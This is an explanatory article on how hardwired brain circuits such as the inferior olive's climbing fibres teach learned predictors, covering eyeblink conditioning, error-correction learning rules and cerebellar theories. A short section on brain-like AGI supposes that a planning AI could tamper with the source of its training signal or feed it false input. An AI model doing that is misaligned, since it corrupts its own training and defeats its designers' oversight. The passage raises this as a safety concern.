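# Hardwired corrective signals as teachers of learned predictors in the brain, and what they suggest for brain-like AGI

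## How one brain circuit can teach another

In neuroscience, a teaching signal is activity in one brain circuit that changes the connections of another, so that the second circuit's later output comes closer to what the animal needed. Some teaching signals appear to come from hardwired circuits, which the genome and normal development build with little help from experience. The circuits they train start with little useful content and acquire it as the animal learns. A hardwired circuit can respond well to pain, food or a blow, but mostly only after they arrive. A trained circuit needs a signal to learn from, but it can then act before they arrive, in response to cues that none of the animal's ancestors ever met.

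The idea that one brain circuit can teach another has a long history in cerebellum research, where the best-studied example is eyeblink conditioning. It now also interests people who think about the safety of future brain-like AI.

### A light, a puff of air and a blink

Eyeblink conditioning pairs a harmless cue with a puff of air to the eye until the cue alone produces a blink. Psychologists first tried it on people, and Gormezano's group popularized it as an animal experiment in the 1960s, according to the review *Translational Approach to Behavioral Learning*.

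Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, describe a typical modern protocol. A mouse walks on a motorised wheel with its head fixed. A white light comes on about 3 cm in front of it. After 300 milliseconds, a needle half a centimetre from its right eye delivers a 50-millisecond puff of air, which makes the mouse blink. The light and puff end together, and the next trial starts 10 to 15 seconds later. Each session has 90 of these paired trials and 10 with the light alone, to measure the mouse's response to the light by itself.

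At first the light has little effect. Over several days the eyelid starts to close after the light comes on and before the puff, rarely and slightly at first, then more often and further. The experimenters film the eye at 900 frames a second and count a learned blink when the lid closes by more than a tenth of its full range, at least 100 milliseconds after the light comes on and before the puff is due. If they then present the light without the puff for long enough, the learned blink fades.

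Psychologists call the light the conditioned stimulus, the puff the unconditioned stimulus (it needs no training to cause a response), and the learned blink the conditioned response. The learned blink peaks close to the moment when the puff is due, so the animal has learned when the puff will come as well as whether it will. The lid also closes at roughly a tenth of the speed of a reflex blink, according to *The perceptual consequences and neurophysiology of eye blinks*, so the learned blink is more than an earlier reflex. An animal needs hundreds of trials to learn it, many more than it needs to learn to fear a tone that comes before a shock, as *Cerebellar contribution to the regulation of defensive states* points out.

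### Inside the circuit

The puff excites nerve endings in the cornea, and signals travel into the brainstem along the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face. One branch of the pathway produces the reflex by driving the muscles that shut the lid. Another branch reaches the inferior olive, a nucleus low in the brainstem, whose cells send axons called climbing fibres to the opposite side of the cerebellum. There they contact Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. The contact is so strong that an impulse in a climbing fibre triggers a distinctive discharge in the Purkinje cell, called the complex spike, and calcium rises in the cell's dendrites.

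The signal about the light takes another route, through the pontine nuclei, also in the brainstem, and along mossy fibres to the granule cells, whose axons (the parallel fibres) run to the Purkinje cells. The parallel fibres also carry many other signals, including some about the mouse's own walking. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 Years Since the Marr, Ito, and Albus Models of the Cerebellum*, estimate that the human cerebellum has about ten trillion synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells, some fifty times the number of all its other modifiable synapses.

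When a climbing-fibre impulse follows parallel-fibre activity by about a tenth of a second, the synapses that were just active weaken. When parallel fibres fire and no climbing-fibre impulse comes, their synapses tend to strengthen. Synapses whose activity is unrelated to the puff therefore weaken at some times and strengthen at others, while those that are regularly active before it mostly weaken. Purkinje cells fire steadily and inhibit the cerebellar nuclei, which carry the cerebellum's output. After training, many Purkinje cells briefly stop firing after the light comes on. This pause releases the nuclei from inhibition, so they can start the blink.

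The classical explanation of that pause, that synapses weaken, is probably incomplete. *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning* (Gornov, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 animal studies and found that the field had moved towards explanations with several mechanisms, including changes in the Purkinje cell's excitability and in the cerebellar nuclei. These explanations differ on where and how the circuit changes, which is a separate question from what instructs the change.

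In general terms, the parallel fibres supply context signals, the many inputs from which any useful cues must come. The Purkinje cells and their synapses form a predictor, a circuit that learns to produce an output matching a signal that arrives later. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this a short-term predictor. Its output here is the command that leads to a blink. The climbing fibres carry the teaching signal.

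A reflex is a good source of training data because the puff that triggers it also determines what the correct response would have been. Air on the right cornea means that the right lid should have been shut at that moment, and this holds for every mouse on every trial. The path from cornea to olive works before the animal has learned anything about lights, and it signals which eye was hit and when. The signal arrives too late to protect the eye on that trial, but it can still train the response for later trials.

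The review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* attributes this advantage to the fixed relation between stimulus and action, but notes that this relation also imposes a limit, because a teacher of this kind needs access to the full set of possible mistakes. That may be practical only for the limited set of behaviours in which the environment shows what the right action would have been, unlike piano playing, where no reflex indicates which finger the pianist should have used.

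### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

The blink is a case of supervised learning, in which the training signal specifies what the output should have been. In reinforcement learning, the signal indicates only how good or bad the result was. *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors based on reward*, a study of human movement, gives the example of learning to make a playground swing go higher. The child can see whether the swing went higher, but can't tell from that whether to lean back sooner or kick harder.

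In practice, supervised learning is faster, because the learner can adjust each connection in the direction that would have reduced the mistake. A reinforcement learner has to vary its behaviour and keep what turns out well, which becomes slow when there are many things to vary. But reinforcement learning works even where nothing can supply the right answer. Many reinforcement learners also build a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go from here. They learn from the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what they had predicted.

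Real teaching signals may fall between these two types. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* sorts theories of learning by how precise their feedback is, from a single number sent to all neurons to signals tailored to each one.

Teaching signals differ in content as well. An outcome signal marks that something happened: air hit the cornea. An error signal gives the gap between what the predictor did and what it should have done: the lid was half open and ought to have been shut. A target signal gives the correct output itself. The founders of cerebellar theory split on exactly this point. In the comparison by Kawato and colleagues, climbing fibres carry the correct output in David Marr's model of 1969, an error in Masao Ito's of 1970, and the unconditioned stimulus in James Albus's of 1971. (Marr's version often goes by the name "teaching signal", a narrower use of the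 term than the one here, which covers all of them.)

An error signal should shrink as performance improves, while a target signal should stay the same, so one way to tell them apart is to track the signal during learning. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* applied this test to the hippocampus, where "place cells" come to fire at particular locations. Far fewer new place cells formed as a session went on, but the instructing input from the entorhinal cortex held steady, which suggests the input is a target signal.

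The blink is harder to interpret because a mouse that shuts its eye in time takes the puff on the lid. Even an outcome signal from the cornea would therefore weaken with training and look like an error signal. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to compare expected and unexpected puffs on trials where the lid stayed open.

### The regions involved

Most candidates for hardwired teachers come from two regions, the brainstem and the hypothalamus. The brainstem joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain and controls breathing, swallowing, blinking and many other functions that have to work from birth. The inferior olive is in its lowest part. The hypothalamus, a small region above the brainstem, monitors the state of the body, including its temperature, water balance and energy stores, and drives hunger, thirst and the release of hormones.

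The main learners are elsewhere in the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, is enough for the simple version of the learned blink. *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents* recounts that animals without a telencephalon (the cerebral cortex and the large structures beneath it) can still acquire this blink, but removing the cerebellum abolishes it. The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in each temporal lobe, learns which cues come before pain or food and acts on the hypothalamus and brainstem to produce responses such as freezing or a faster heartbeat.

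The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select actions. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain, the top of the brainstem, send axons to the striatum. Their firing largely follows the prediction error of reinforcement learning, and synapses in the striatum need dopamine to change in the way this learning requires.

In 1999 Kenji Doya proposed that the cerebellum does supervised learning, the basal ganglia do reinforcement learning, and the cerebral cortex does unsupervised learning (finding patterns without any teacher). This division is still a useful first approximation. Kawato and colleagues accept it for the small circuit around each Purkinje cell but reject it for whole regions, and argue that all three regions take part in reinforcement learning.

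### Five tests for a hardwired teacher

A strict standard for calling a signal a teacher would have five requirements, because arriving at the right time is not enough.

1. It carries the right information: it occurs when the predictor's output was wrong or missing, or when the outcome to be predicted arrives.
2. Supplying it artificially causes learning.
3. Removing it prevents learning.
4. Its wiring does not depend on what the learner has learned.
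5. It trains the output that it corrects.

Recordings from neurons can show what information a signal carries, such as whether it follows air puffs or mistakes, but not whether anything learns from it. Climbing fibre recordings are hard to interpret because the fibres fire only about once a second at rest and many of the complex spikes they trigger have no evident connection with the task.

Stimulation shows whether the signal is sufficient for learning. Experimenters usually use optogenetics, putting light-sensitive proteins into chosen neurons and then exciting or silencing those neurons with a laser. But stimulation may also move the eyelid, and that movement could cause the learning. Silva and colleagues avoided this problem by exciting climbing fibres without causing a proper blink, and their mice still learned. Even so, a brain might be able to learn from a signal it does not normally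 use.

To test whether learning depends on the climbing fibres' signal, early experimenters destroyed the inferior olive or injected drugs into it. Both methods disturb the whole loop between the olive and the cerebellum continuously, not just during the air puff. A laser can instead silence the climbing fibres for a few hundred milliseconds around each puff. The essential control is to check that the animal still blinks at the puff, because an animal that couldn't feel it would fail to learn whether or not the climbing fibres carry a teaching signal.

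Evidence for the independence of the wiring comes from anatomy, development and comparison between species. The inferior olive shows why each pathway has to be tested separately, rather than the nucleus as a whole. Besides direct input from the face, it receives indirect input from the cerebral cortex and the midbrain, and after training, climbing fibres begin to respond to the light as well as the puff. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* discusses how learned signals might reach the olive, possibly through new branches that mossy fibres grow during learning. The same climbing fibre can therefore carry a hardwired signal at one moment and a learned one at the next. The pathway from the cornea to the olive may well pass the test of independence while other inputs to the olive fail it.

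Showing that a teaching signal matches the output it trains takes both behavioural and anatomical evidence. In the cerebellum, *Evaluation of Teaching Signals for Motor Control in the Cerebellum* distinguishes a sensory error, which concerns the resulting movement, from a motor error, which concerns the command to the muscles. *Error detection and representation in the olivo-cerebellar system* includes the blink among cases where the olive receives a sensory error. The blink circuit must therefore convert a signal about air on the right cornea into more drive to the right eyelid. The layout of its connections seems to do this, because each patch of the olive sends signals to a patch of cerebellum that controls the matching muscles. Kawato and colleagues state the general requirement that the circuit downstream of the cerebellum must have the right sign and coordinates, or learning would make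 the error larger. Researchers have confirmed this in detail for some eye movements, but not for most other behaviour.

This last test also separates a supervisor from a general reward. Dopamine could meet all the other conditions and still do badly on this one, because a signal that things went better than expected does not specify which output should change or how. A teaching signal that passes the test is still not necessarily the same thing as the reflex. When Silva and colleagues stimulated granule cells, the mice blinked but learned nothing, so the correction can occur without learning.

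Few experiments address more than one or two of these conditions. Of the 74 studies that Gornov and colleagues reviewed, 45 interfered with Purkinje cells or related mechanisms and 32 measured the cells' properties, but only three did both. The interventions were mostly in mice, and the measurements were most often in ferrets. So even for the blink, the evidence has to be combined from different laboratories and species.

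### The interest for brain-like AGI

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses learning and decision algorithms similar to the brain's. Its designers would be in a position similar to the genome's, because they would write the fixed parts in advance without knowing what the learned parts would come to contain or where in them any given concept would sit. They could act on the system through a reward channel, which delivers their evaluations and trains it, and an override channel, through which they or some fixed code can stop it or replace its output. In the mouse, a single puff of air to the eye does both jobs, shutting the lid regardless of what the cerebellum was doing and training the cerebellum to shut it sooner.

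Eyelid learning is a very easy case, though, because a mouse cannot tamper with its own inferior olive, the source of the training signal. A system able to plan might find ways to alter the source of its training signal or feed it false input. Hardwiring that source at the start gives little assurance if the system can change it later.

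## The learning rules in theory

A circuit that receives a teaching signal also needs a rule for how much to change its connections and in which direction. Psychologists, engineers and neuroscientists have proposed several such rules, some nearly identical. All of them depend on ground truth, a signal the learner can treat as correct, but they differ in where that signal comes from.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

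In Pavlovian conditioning an animal learns that one stimulus comes before another, as the light comes before the puff of air. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a formula for how much it learns on each trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, roughly how strongly the animal expects the outcome when it meets that cue. ΔV is the change in V on a single trial. λ is the highest strength that the outcome can support. It is larger for a strong puff than for a weak one, and zero when no puff comes. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial, so it represents the animal's whole expectation, and the bracket is the prediction error. α and β set the speed of learning. α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β on the outcome, and both lie between 0 and 1 (Pearce and Bouton, 2001, *Theories of Associative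 Learning in Animals*).

Suppose αβ = 0.2 and λ = 1. A new light starts with a strength of 0, so the first pairing adds 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.20. The second adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.16, for a total of 0.36, and the third brings the total to 0.49. The steps shrink as the expectation approaches the outcome, which produces the curve common in conditioning, steep at first and then flatter.

Older theories had a similar formula, but they compared the outcome with the strength of each cue separately. The new rule compares it with the sum of the strengths, which makes cues compete. Suppose the light has already reached 1 and the experimenter adds a tone, with the same puff following both. The expectation is 1 + 0, so the error is zero and the tone gains nothing, however often the puff follows it. Leon Kamin had found this effect, called blocking, in rats a few years earlier. A half-trained light blocks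 only partly. If its strength is 0.49, the tone gains 0.10 on its first trial.

Overexpectation is odder, because the cues lose value even though the puff is as strong as ever and comes when it is due. A light and a tone are trained separately until each is worth 1, then presented together with the usual single puff. The animal expects 2, so the error is −1 and each cue loses 0.20.

| Pairings with the puff | A new cue alone | A new cue beside a fully trained one | Each of two fully trained cues, now together |
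|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Strengths can also fall below zero. If a puff follows the light except when the tone comes with it, the tone's strength drifts towards −1 and the tone becomes a sign of safety. If that tone and a new cue are then paired with a puff, the expectation is −1, so the error is 2 and the new cue gains 0.40 on one trial, twice the normal amount. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, counts this "superconditioning", along with overexpectation, among the effects that error-correction models predicted before anyone had seen them.

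The same puff can therefore strengthen a cue, leave it alone or weaken it, depending on what the animal already expected. A hardwired pathway from the cornea could supply λ but not the whole error, because ΣV is learned. Either the learner's prediction has to travel back and cancel part of the signal from the body, or the subtraction has to happen inside the learner.

Rescorla called the rule oversimplified and, in many ways, demonstrably wrong. For example, presenting a cue repeatedly on its own slows later learning about it, but the formula gives no change because λ and V are both zero. His later experiments also suggested that two cues trained together do not always change by the same amount, which undermines the rule's use of a shared error. Nicholas Mackintosh had offered an alternative in 1975, in which each cue has its own error and animals stop attending to cues that predict the outcome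 less well than others do. This also explains blocking. Pearce and Bouton found evidence for both accounts and thought it likely that blocking has more than one cause.

### The same rule in engineering

In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a method for training a simple electronic learner. It multiplies each input x by an adjustable weight w, adds up the results and compares the sum with a desired output d. Each weight then changes by

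Δw = μ(d − Σwx)x

where μ sets the speed. Let x be 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and write λ for d, V for w and αβ for μ. The result is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the near-identity in 1981.

Engineers call the method "least mean squares" because it minimises the mean squared error. The squared error is (d − Σwx)², and its slope with respect to any one weight is −2(d − Σwx)x. The rule moves each weight a small step down that slope. This takes little computation, because each connection needs only its own input and one error that all the connections share. Widrow and Lehr, in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, call the idea behind this and related methods "minimal disturbance", which means correcting the present mistake while disturbing earlier learning as little as possible.

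Engineers can usually say where d comes from. In an echo canceller on a telephone line, the returning signal is the target, and the filter learns to predict the part of it that is an echo. In other applications, a person labels the examples. In the conditioning formula, λ is a given, and the theory includes no account of which part of the nervous system provides it.

### Temporal-difference learning

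The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a trial as one moment. It has no way to represent that a light came on well before the food, or that a second cue came in between. Sutton and Barto extended it by comparing predictions at successive moments:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ (delta) is the error, r is the reward from this step, and V is the value function, which estimates the reward still to come. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step the learner moves V(now) part of the way towards r + γV(next).

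Sutton (1988) traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which rated each board position and used the difference between successive ratings to adjust the earlier one. If the program rated one position highly and the next one poorly, it could lower the first rating before the game ended.

Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a tone, then a click, and then gets food worth 1. Suppose also that γ is 1 and that each value moves halfway to its target on every trial. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the moments before it never gain any value.

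On the first trial all the values are 0 and nothing is surprising until the food arrives, which gives an error of 1. The value of the click, the last thing before the food, rises to 0.5. On the second trial the click itself causes an error, because the animal goes from expecting nothing to expecting 0.5. That raises the value of the tone to 0.25. The food now produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. As this repeats, the error moves back along the sequence:

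| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the click | Error at the food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The errors add up to 1 on every trial. By the tenth trial, nearly all the error comes at the light, the only event the animal can't foresee. If the experimenter then withholds the food, the error when it was due is close to −1. With γ at 0.9, the values would settle at 1 for the click, 0.9 for the tone and 0.81 for the light.

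Starkweather and Uchida describe the match between this pattern and the firing of dopamine neurons as exceptional.

Under the temporal-difference rule, a cue that has gained value can train another cue that comes before it, even on a trial with no food. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a new cue that accompanies a trained one without the food would only become a signal that no food is coming. The temporal-difference rule is more powerful, but most of its training signal comes from the learner's own estimates, and only r comes from outside. Some theories tie r to bodily need, so that water is worth more to a thirsty animal, but the rule works the same way whatever r measures. If some circuit delivered r for a useless event, the animal would learn an equally orderly chain of cues leading to it.

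### Marr, Albus and Ito on the cerebellum

The conditioning rules describe behaviour and could apply to many kinds of circuit, whereas the three cerebellar theories from around 1970 started from the anatomy. All three treat the parallel fibres as context and the climbing fibre as teacher, and place the learning at the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells. They differ on what the climbing fibre carries and on whether those synapses strengthen or weaken.

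Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, supposed that every action is a sequence of elemental movements, each with its own cell in the inferior olive. While someone practises the action, the cerebral cortex commands each movement and the matching olive cell fires. Its climbing fibre excites a Purkinje cell while parallel fibres bring that cell information about the context, such as the position of the limbs. In Marr's theory, the parallel fibre synapses active at that moment grow stronger. After enough practice, the context alone makes the Purkinje cell fire, which causes the movement. That movement creates the context for the next one, so the cerebral cortex only has to start the sequence.

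Marr also tried to explain why there are so many granule cells. He estimated that some 7,000 mossy fibres influence each Purkinje cell through about 200,000 parallel fibres, and he proposed that each granule cell responds to a small combination of mossy fibres. If two contexts share 80% of their active mossy fibres, they share only 33% of their five-fibre combinations. Two similar contexts therefore reach the Purkinje cell as quite different patterns, so it can learn to respond to one but not the other.

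James Albus, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, independently arrived at much the same scheme. He started from the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that sorts patterns into two classes by adding up weighted inputs. But *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (Albus, 1971) has learning weaken synapses instead of strengthening them. A burst in the climbing fibre makes the Purkinje cell stop its ordinary firing for 15 to 30 milliseconds. Albus proposed that if the parallel fibres make the cell fire again near the end of this pause, that firing counts as an error, and each active synapse weakens in proportion to how hard it was driving the cell. Eventually the context produces the pause, and so the movement, without the climbing fibre.

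Albus argued that learning could be stable only if it worked mainly by weakening synapses. In his scheme, the synapses stop changing once a Purkinje cell pauses on time, because it then makes no more errors. He added that parallel-fibre synapses on nearby inhibitory cells should weaken in the same way, so that a Purkinje cell could learn to fire more as well as less. He estimated that the cell could then tell apart about 200,000 patterns instead of about 200.

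Masao Ito agreed with Albus about the direction. But while Marr and Albus thought the cerebellum controlled movement by itself, Ito thought it was a side path that adjusts a main path elsewhere in the brain. When the head turns, for instance, a brainstem reflex turns the eyes the other way to keep the image still. If the reflex is too weak or too strong, the image slips across the retina, and climbing fibres signal the slip as an error.

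Kawato and colleagues show that Ito's version amounts to the Widrow–Hoff rule with a minus sign. Let y be the Purkinje cell's firing, measured from its usual level, and T the drive that the movement needs. Because the cell inhibits, −y should come to equal T, so the error is T + y. If a climbing fibre's firing above its resting rate is proportional to that error, each synapse should change by

Δw = −ε × (climbing-fibre firing − resting rate) × x

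where x is the activity of the parallel fibre and ε sets the speed. With T = 1 and steps of 0.2, y goes to −0.20, −0.36 and −0.49, which is the acquisition curve of the Rescorla–Wagner rule upside down. When the climbing fibre is quieter than usual the bracket is negative and active synapses strengthen. There is little room for this, since the fibre's resting rate is already close to zero.

The equation contains y, the learner's own output, so the olive has to receive some version of it. The known inhibitory pathway from the cerebellar nuclei to the olive could provide this. As the Purkinje cells learn to pause, the nuclei become more active and damp the olive's response to the puff. This loop could do at least part of the subtraction that a fixed pathway from the cornea cannot do alone.

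Nobody had seen a climbing fibre change a parallel-fibre synapse when Marr and Albus wrote. Ito and Masanobu Kano found the weakening in 1982, as *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (2019) recounts, and researchers found strengthening in the absence of climbing-fibre input a few years later. The cerebellum needs both because climbing fibres also fire without an error, and with weakening alone this background activity would gradually weaken the synapses too much.

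In one later experiment, a burst of climbing-fibre impulses weakened the synapses, but a single impulse strengthened them. Whether they weaken or strengthen seems to depend on how much calcium enters the Purkinje cell's dendrites. The 2019 review argues that each climbing-fibre response is graded, although theorists had treated it as all or nothing. An all-or-nothing response would be a poor teaching signal, because it would be the same for a large error, a small error or background noise.

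The three theories differ more about the source of ground truth than their overall similarity suggests. In Marr's theory, the cerebral cortex instructs the cerebellum, and must already be able to perform the action, however clumsily. The cortex is itself a learner, and the cerebellum only makes a skill automatic. But Marr also described a second arrangement, for posture and balance, in which sense organs drive the olive cell directly and the matching Purkinje cell's output usually reduces those organs' activity. This is effectively a hardwired corrective teacher, even if Marr didn't call it that. Ito's retinal slip is another such teacher. Albus left the source fairly open, though he thought climbing fibres carry information from higher centres as well as from the body.

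### Feedback-error learning

The brain still has to convert an error such as retinal slip into muscle commands, which is much harder for an arm with several joints than for the eye. In 1987 Mitsuo Kawato and colleagues proposed a scheme they called feedback-error learning, in which the brain doesn't have to learn this conversion separately because a reflex already performs it.

It has two controllers working side by side. One is a crude feedback controller, such as a reflex, which senses a deviation and pushes against it. The other is a learned controller that issues its command in advance, on the basis of context. The muscles receive the sum of the two. The reflex's command also serves as the training error for the learned controller:

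Δw = ε × (reflex command) × x

Holding your arm level when someone puts a weight in your hand might take 10 extra units of muscle command. At first the learned controller contributes nothing, so the arm sags, and after a delay the reflex supplies all 10 units. With ε = 0.2, the sight of the weight triggers 2.0 units in advance after the first trial, 3.6 after the second and 4.9 after the third. The reflex therefore supplies 8.0 units on the second trial, 6.4 on the third and 5.1 on the fourth. Eventually the learned controller supplies the whole command as the weight arrives, so the arm doesn't sag and the reflex adds nothing.

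No part of this arrangement has to contain the number 10 beforehand. The reflex can be late and clumsy as long as it pushes in the right direction and stops when the arm is where it should be. It already issues muscle commands, so its signal trains the same output that it corrects. Providing a correction in the right terms is the hardest requirement for a hardwired teacher to meet, and feedback-error learning shows how an ordinary reflex could meet it.

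The best support comes from the reflex by which the eyes follow a large moving scene. In this reflex, parallel fibres carry the scene's motion in visual coordinates, while climbing fibres carry an error in the coordinates of the eye muscles. Kawato and colleagues call this a very rare case in which an experiment can distinguish the two coordinate systems. For the blink, they allow that the climbing fibres could carry either a sensory or a motor error.

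The ground truth in this theory is the reflex's resting point, the state in which it stops pushing, so the learned controller reproduces any error in that point. If a miscalibrated reflex settles with the arm two centimetres too low, training will produce a controller that moves the arm quickly and smoothly to that same position. Learning also stops whenever the reflex stops pushing, whether because the arm is level or because the reflex's sensor has failed.

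### The cerebellum as a Smith predictor

Chris Miall and colleagues proposed a different role for the cerebellum in 1993, starting from the problem of delayed feedback. Visual feedback about a moving hand reaches the brain's motor system a tenth of a second or more late, and a controller that reacts to old information tends to overshoot.

Suppose a hand is 10 cm from its target, and at each step the controller uses visual feedback to move it half the remaining distance. If the feedback is two steps old, the hand moves to 5, 10, 15 and then 17.5 cm from its starting point before the controller begins to bring it back. With up-to-date feedback, it would move to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 cm and then settle on the target.

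In the 1950s, the engineer Otto Smith devised a way to control industrial plants whose feedback is delayed. A Smith predictor contains a model of the plant that immediately estimates what each command will do, and the controller acts on this estimate instead of waiting for feedback. A second model reproduces the delay, holding back a copy of the estimate until the real feedback arrives, so that the system compares the two for the same moment. Miall and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum contains both models, with the limb in place of the plant. Any mismatch between the delayed prediction and the actual sensation would correct the current movement and train the model of the limb.

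Here the cerebellum learns a forward model, which predicts the likely result of a command. Kawato's learned controller is an inverse model, which takes a desired result and produces the command that would achieve it. The two need different teaching signals. A forward model's correct output is by definition the sensory input that follows the command, so training it requires no reflex and no judgement about whether the movement was good, and every movement, including a bad one, provides a usable training example.

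A hardwired corrective signal is therefore much less important in this account. The genome has to provide sense organs and a circuit that makes the comparison, but it doesn't have to specify where the hand should be. A forward model doesn't determine where to reach either, so some other system has to set the goal. The scheme also depends on accurate timing. If the internal delay is wrong by 20 milliseconds, a hand moving at 50 cm a second will seem to be a centimetre out of place, and training on that error will make a correct model less accurate.

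### How far theory can go

Theories of this sort can show what a signal would have to contain to produce learning, and that a signal with those contents would be enough. They can also make risky predictions, and Marr made his unusually easy to check by stating which ones could be wrong without refuting his theory. He listed the strengthening of parallel-fibre synapses as essential, but the evidence went against him. The Japanese encyclopaedia article *マーの小脳理論* (Marr's theory of the cerebellum) finds that most of the theory's other components, including a single site of learning and the coding by granule cells, have also been largely refuted or lack positive support. The idea that climbing fibres supervise motor learning has survived.

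Marr and Albus relied on the same published anatomy but reached opposite conclusions about the synapses, so the wiring diagram did not settle the learning rule. A good fit to behaviour does not settle the mechanism either. In *The cerebellar microcircuit as an adaptive filter*, Dean, Porrill and colleagues (2010) concluded that many models in the Marr–Albus tradition are in effect adaptive filters, which engineers train with rules like Widrow and Hoff's. But Dawson (2008) showed that the perceptron and the Rescorla–Wagner model, although formally equivalent, can predict different results for some conditioning experiments because they carry out their calculations differently.

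Experiments can test whether the brain depends on a proposed mechanism, but they too can mislead. In 2011 researchers reported that mutant mice learned normally even though their parallel-fibre synapses did not weaken, which seemed to refute Albus and Ito. In 2016 another group produced the weakening in the same kinds of mice with stronger stimulation. In 2018 a third group used light to interfere with it in otherwise normal mice and found that the weakening contributes directly to the adjustment of eye reflexes. Kawato and colleagues now say there is a consensus that it is important.

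The equations are the same whether the teacher is innate or learned. λ, d, r and the reflex command are all external inputs, which could come from a gene-built pathway or another learned circuit. Some of them must arguably be innate, because a chain of learners that train one another needs a first teaching signal that was not itself learned. In temporal-difference learning, for example, if r is always zero, a learner that initially predicts zero never makes an error and so never learns, even if the animal is starving.

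## Behavioural experiments on Pavlovian conditioning

If learning depends on prediction error, an animal should learn a lot from an unexpected shock and very little from the same shock when it expects it. Psychologists tested this long before anyone recorded from the neurons involved, by controlling what an animal expected, keeping the outcome the same and measuring what the animal learned.

### Kamin's blocking experiment

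In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) studied hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. Four times a day, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. A rat presses less during a signal it has learned to fear. Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal made no difference, and 0 means the rat did not press at all during the signal.

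At the end he tested each group with the light alone:

| Training, always ending in shock | Ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together (8 trials) | 0.05 |
| Noise (16), then noise and light together (8) | 0.45 |
| Noise (24), never the light | 0.44 |
| Noise with a weak shock (16), then noise and light with a strong shock (8) | 0.14 |
| Noise with a strong shock (8), then noise and light with the same strong shock (8) | 0.36 |

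The rats in the first two rows received the same number of light-shock pairings. Those with no earlier training almost stopped pressing when the light came on, whereas those that had already learned that the noise predicted shock behaved much like rats that had never seen the light. Pairing the light with shock was therefore not enough on its own to produce learning.

The rats noticed the light, contrary to Kamin's first guess that the noise held their attention too firmly. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last trial with noise alone to 0.15 when the light first joined it, before the shock on that trial could have had any effect. Raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when the light was introduced removed most of the blocking, but using a strong shock from the start did not, so the change in intensity was what mattered. Kamin proposed that a shock produces learning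 only if it surprises the animal, perhaps because surprise makes the animal search its memory of what has just happened.

Rescorla had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Rescorla (1968) describes and then extends an experiment in which two groups received the same number of pairings of a signal with shock, but one group also received shocks at other times. Only the group without the extra shocks learned to fear the signal. The error rule can explain this if the chamber counts as a cue. Shocks without the signal make the chamber frightening, and the chamber then blocks learning about the signal.

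### Losing fear and learning safety

Overexpectation is a stricter test of the error rule than blocking. Blocking is a failure to learn, which can have many causes, but in overexpectation the rule predicts that animals will respond less to cues they have already learned. In 1970, Rescorla trained rats to fear two cues separately, then presented both cues at once with the usual shock. The rats feared each cue less afterwards. In 2004, James Kehoe and Natasha White found the same kind of loss in the eyelid responses of rabbits. If the teaching signal only marked the arrival of the outcome, those responses should have stayed strong.

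Conditioned inhibition is learning that a cue means the outcome won't come. The experimenter pairs one cue with shock, but omits the shock whenever a second cue accompanies the first. To count as an inhibitor, the second cue must reduce the response to some other frightening cue, and it must be slow to become frightening when the experimenter finally pairs it with shock. Both tests are necessary because a merely distracting cue might pass the first and a cue the animal ignores might pass the second. Bach Lab's *Benchmark list* (2026), which grades conditioning phenomena from AA down to C, gives conditioned inhibition an A and lists demonstrations in snails, rats, pigeons, dogs and people.

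Kamin's rats quickly learned that a light added to a feared noise meant no shock. After 16 pairings of noise and shock, one group got the noise and light together without shock. By the second such trial, their suppression ratio (0 is complete suppression of lever pressing, 0.5 is none) was 0.31, against 0.02 in rats that got the noise alone without shock. By the eighth it was 0.41. When Kamin then removed the light, the ratio fell to 0.17, so much of the fear of the noise remained. By then, the rats that had heard the noise alone had a ratio of 0.33. The first group had learned to link the absence of shock partly to the light, so the noise lost less of its power to cause fear.

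A hardwired pathway from the skin can't teach the brain about safety on its own, because it carries no signal either when an expected shock fails to come or when no shock was expected. To learn about safety, the brain has to combine the absence of that signal with a learned expectation. Behavioural evidence alone is enough to show this.

### Where the simple rule fails

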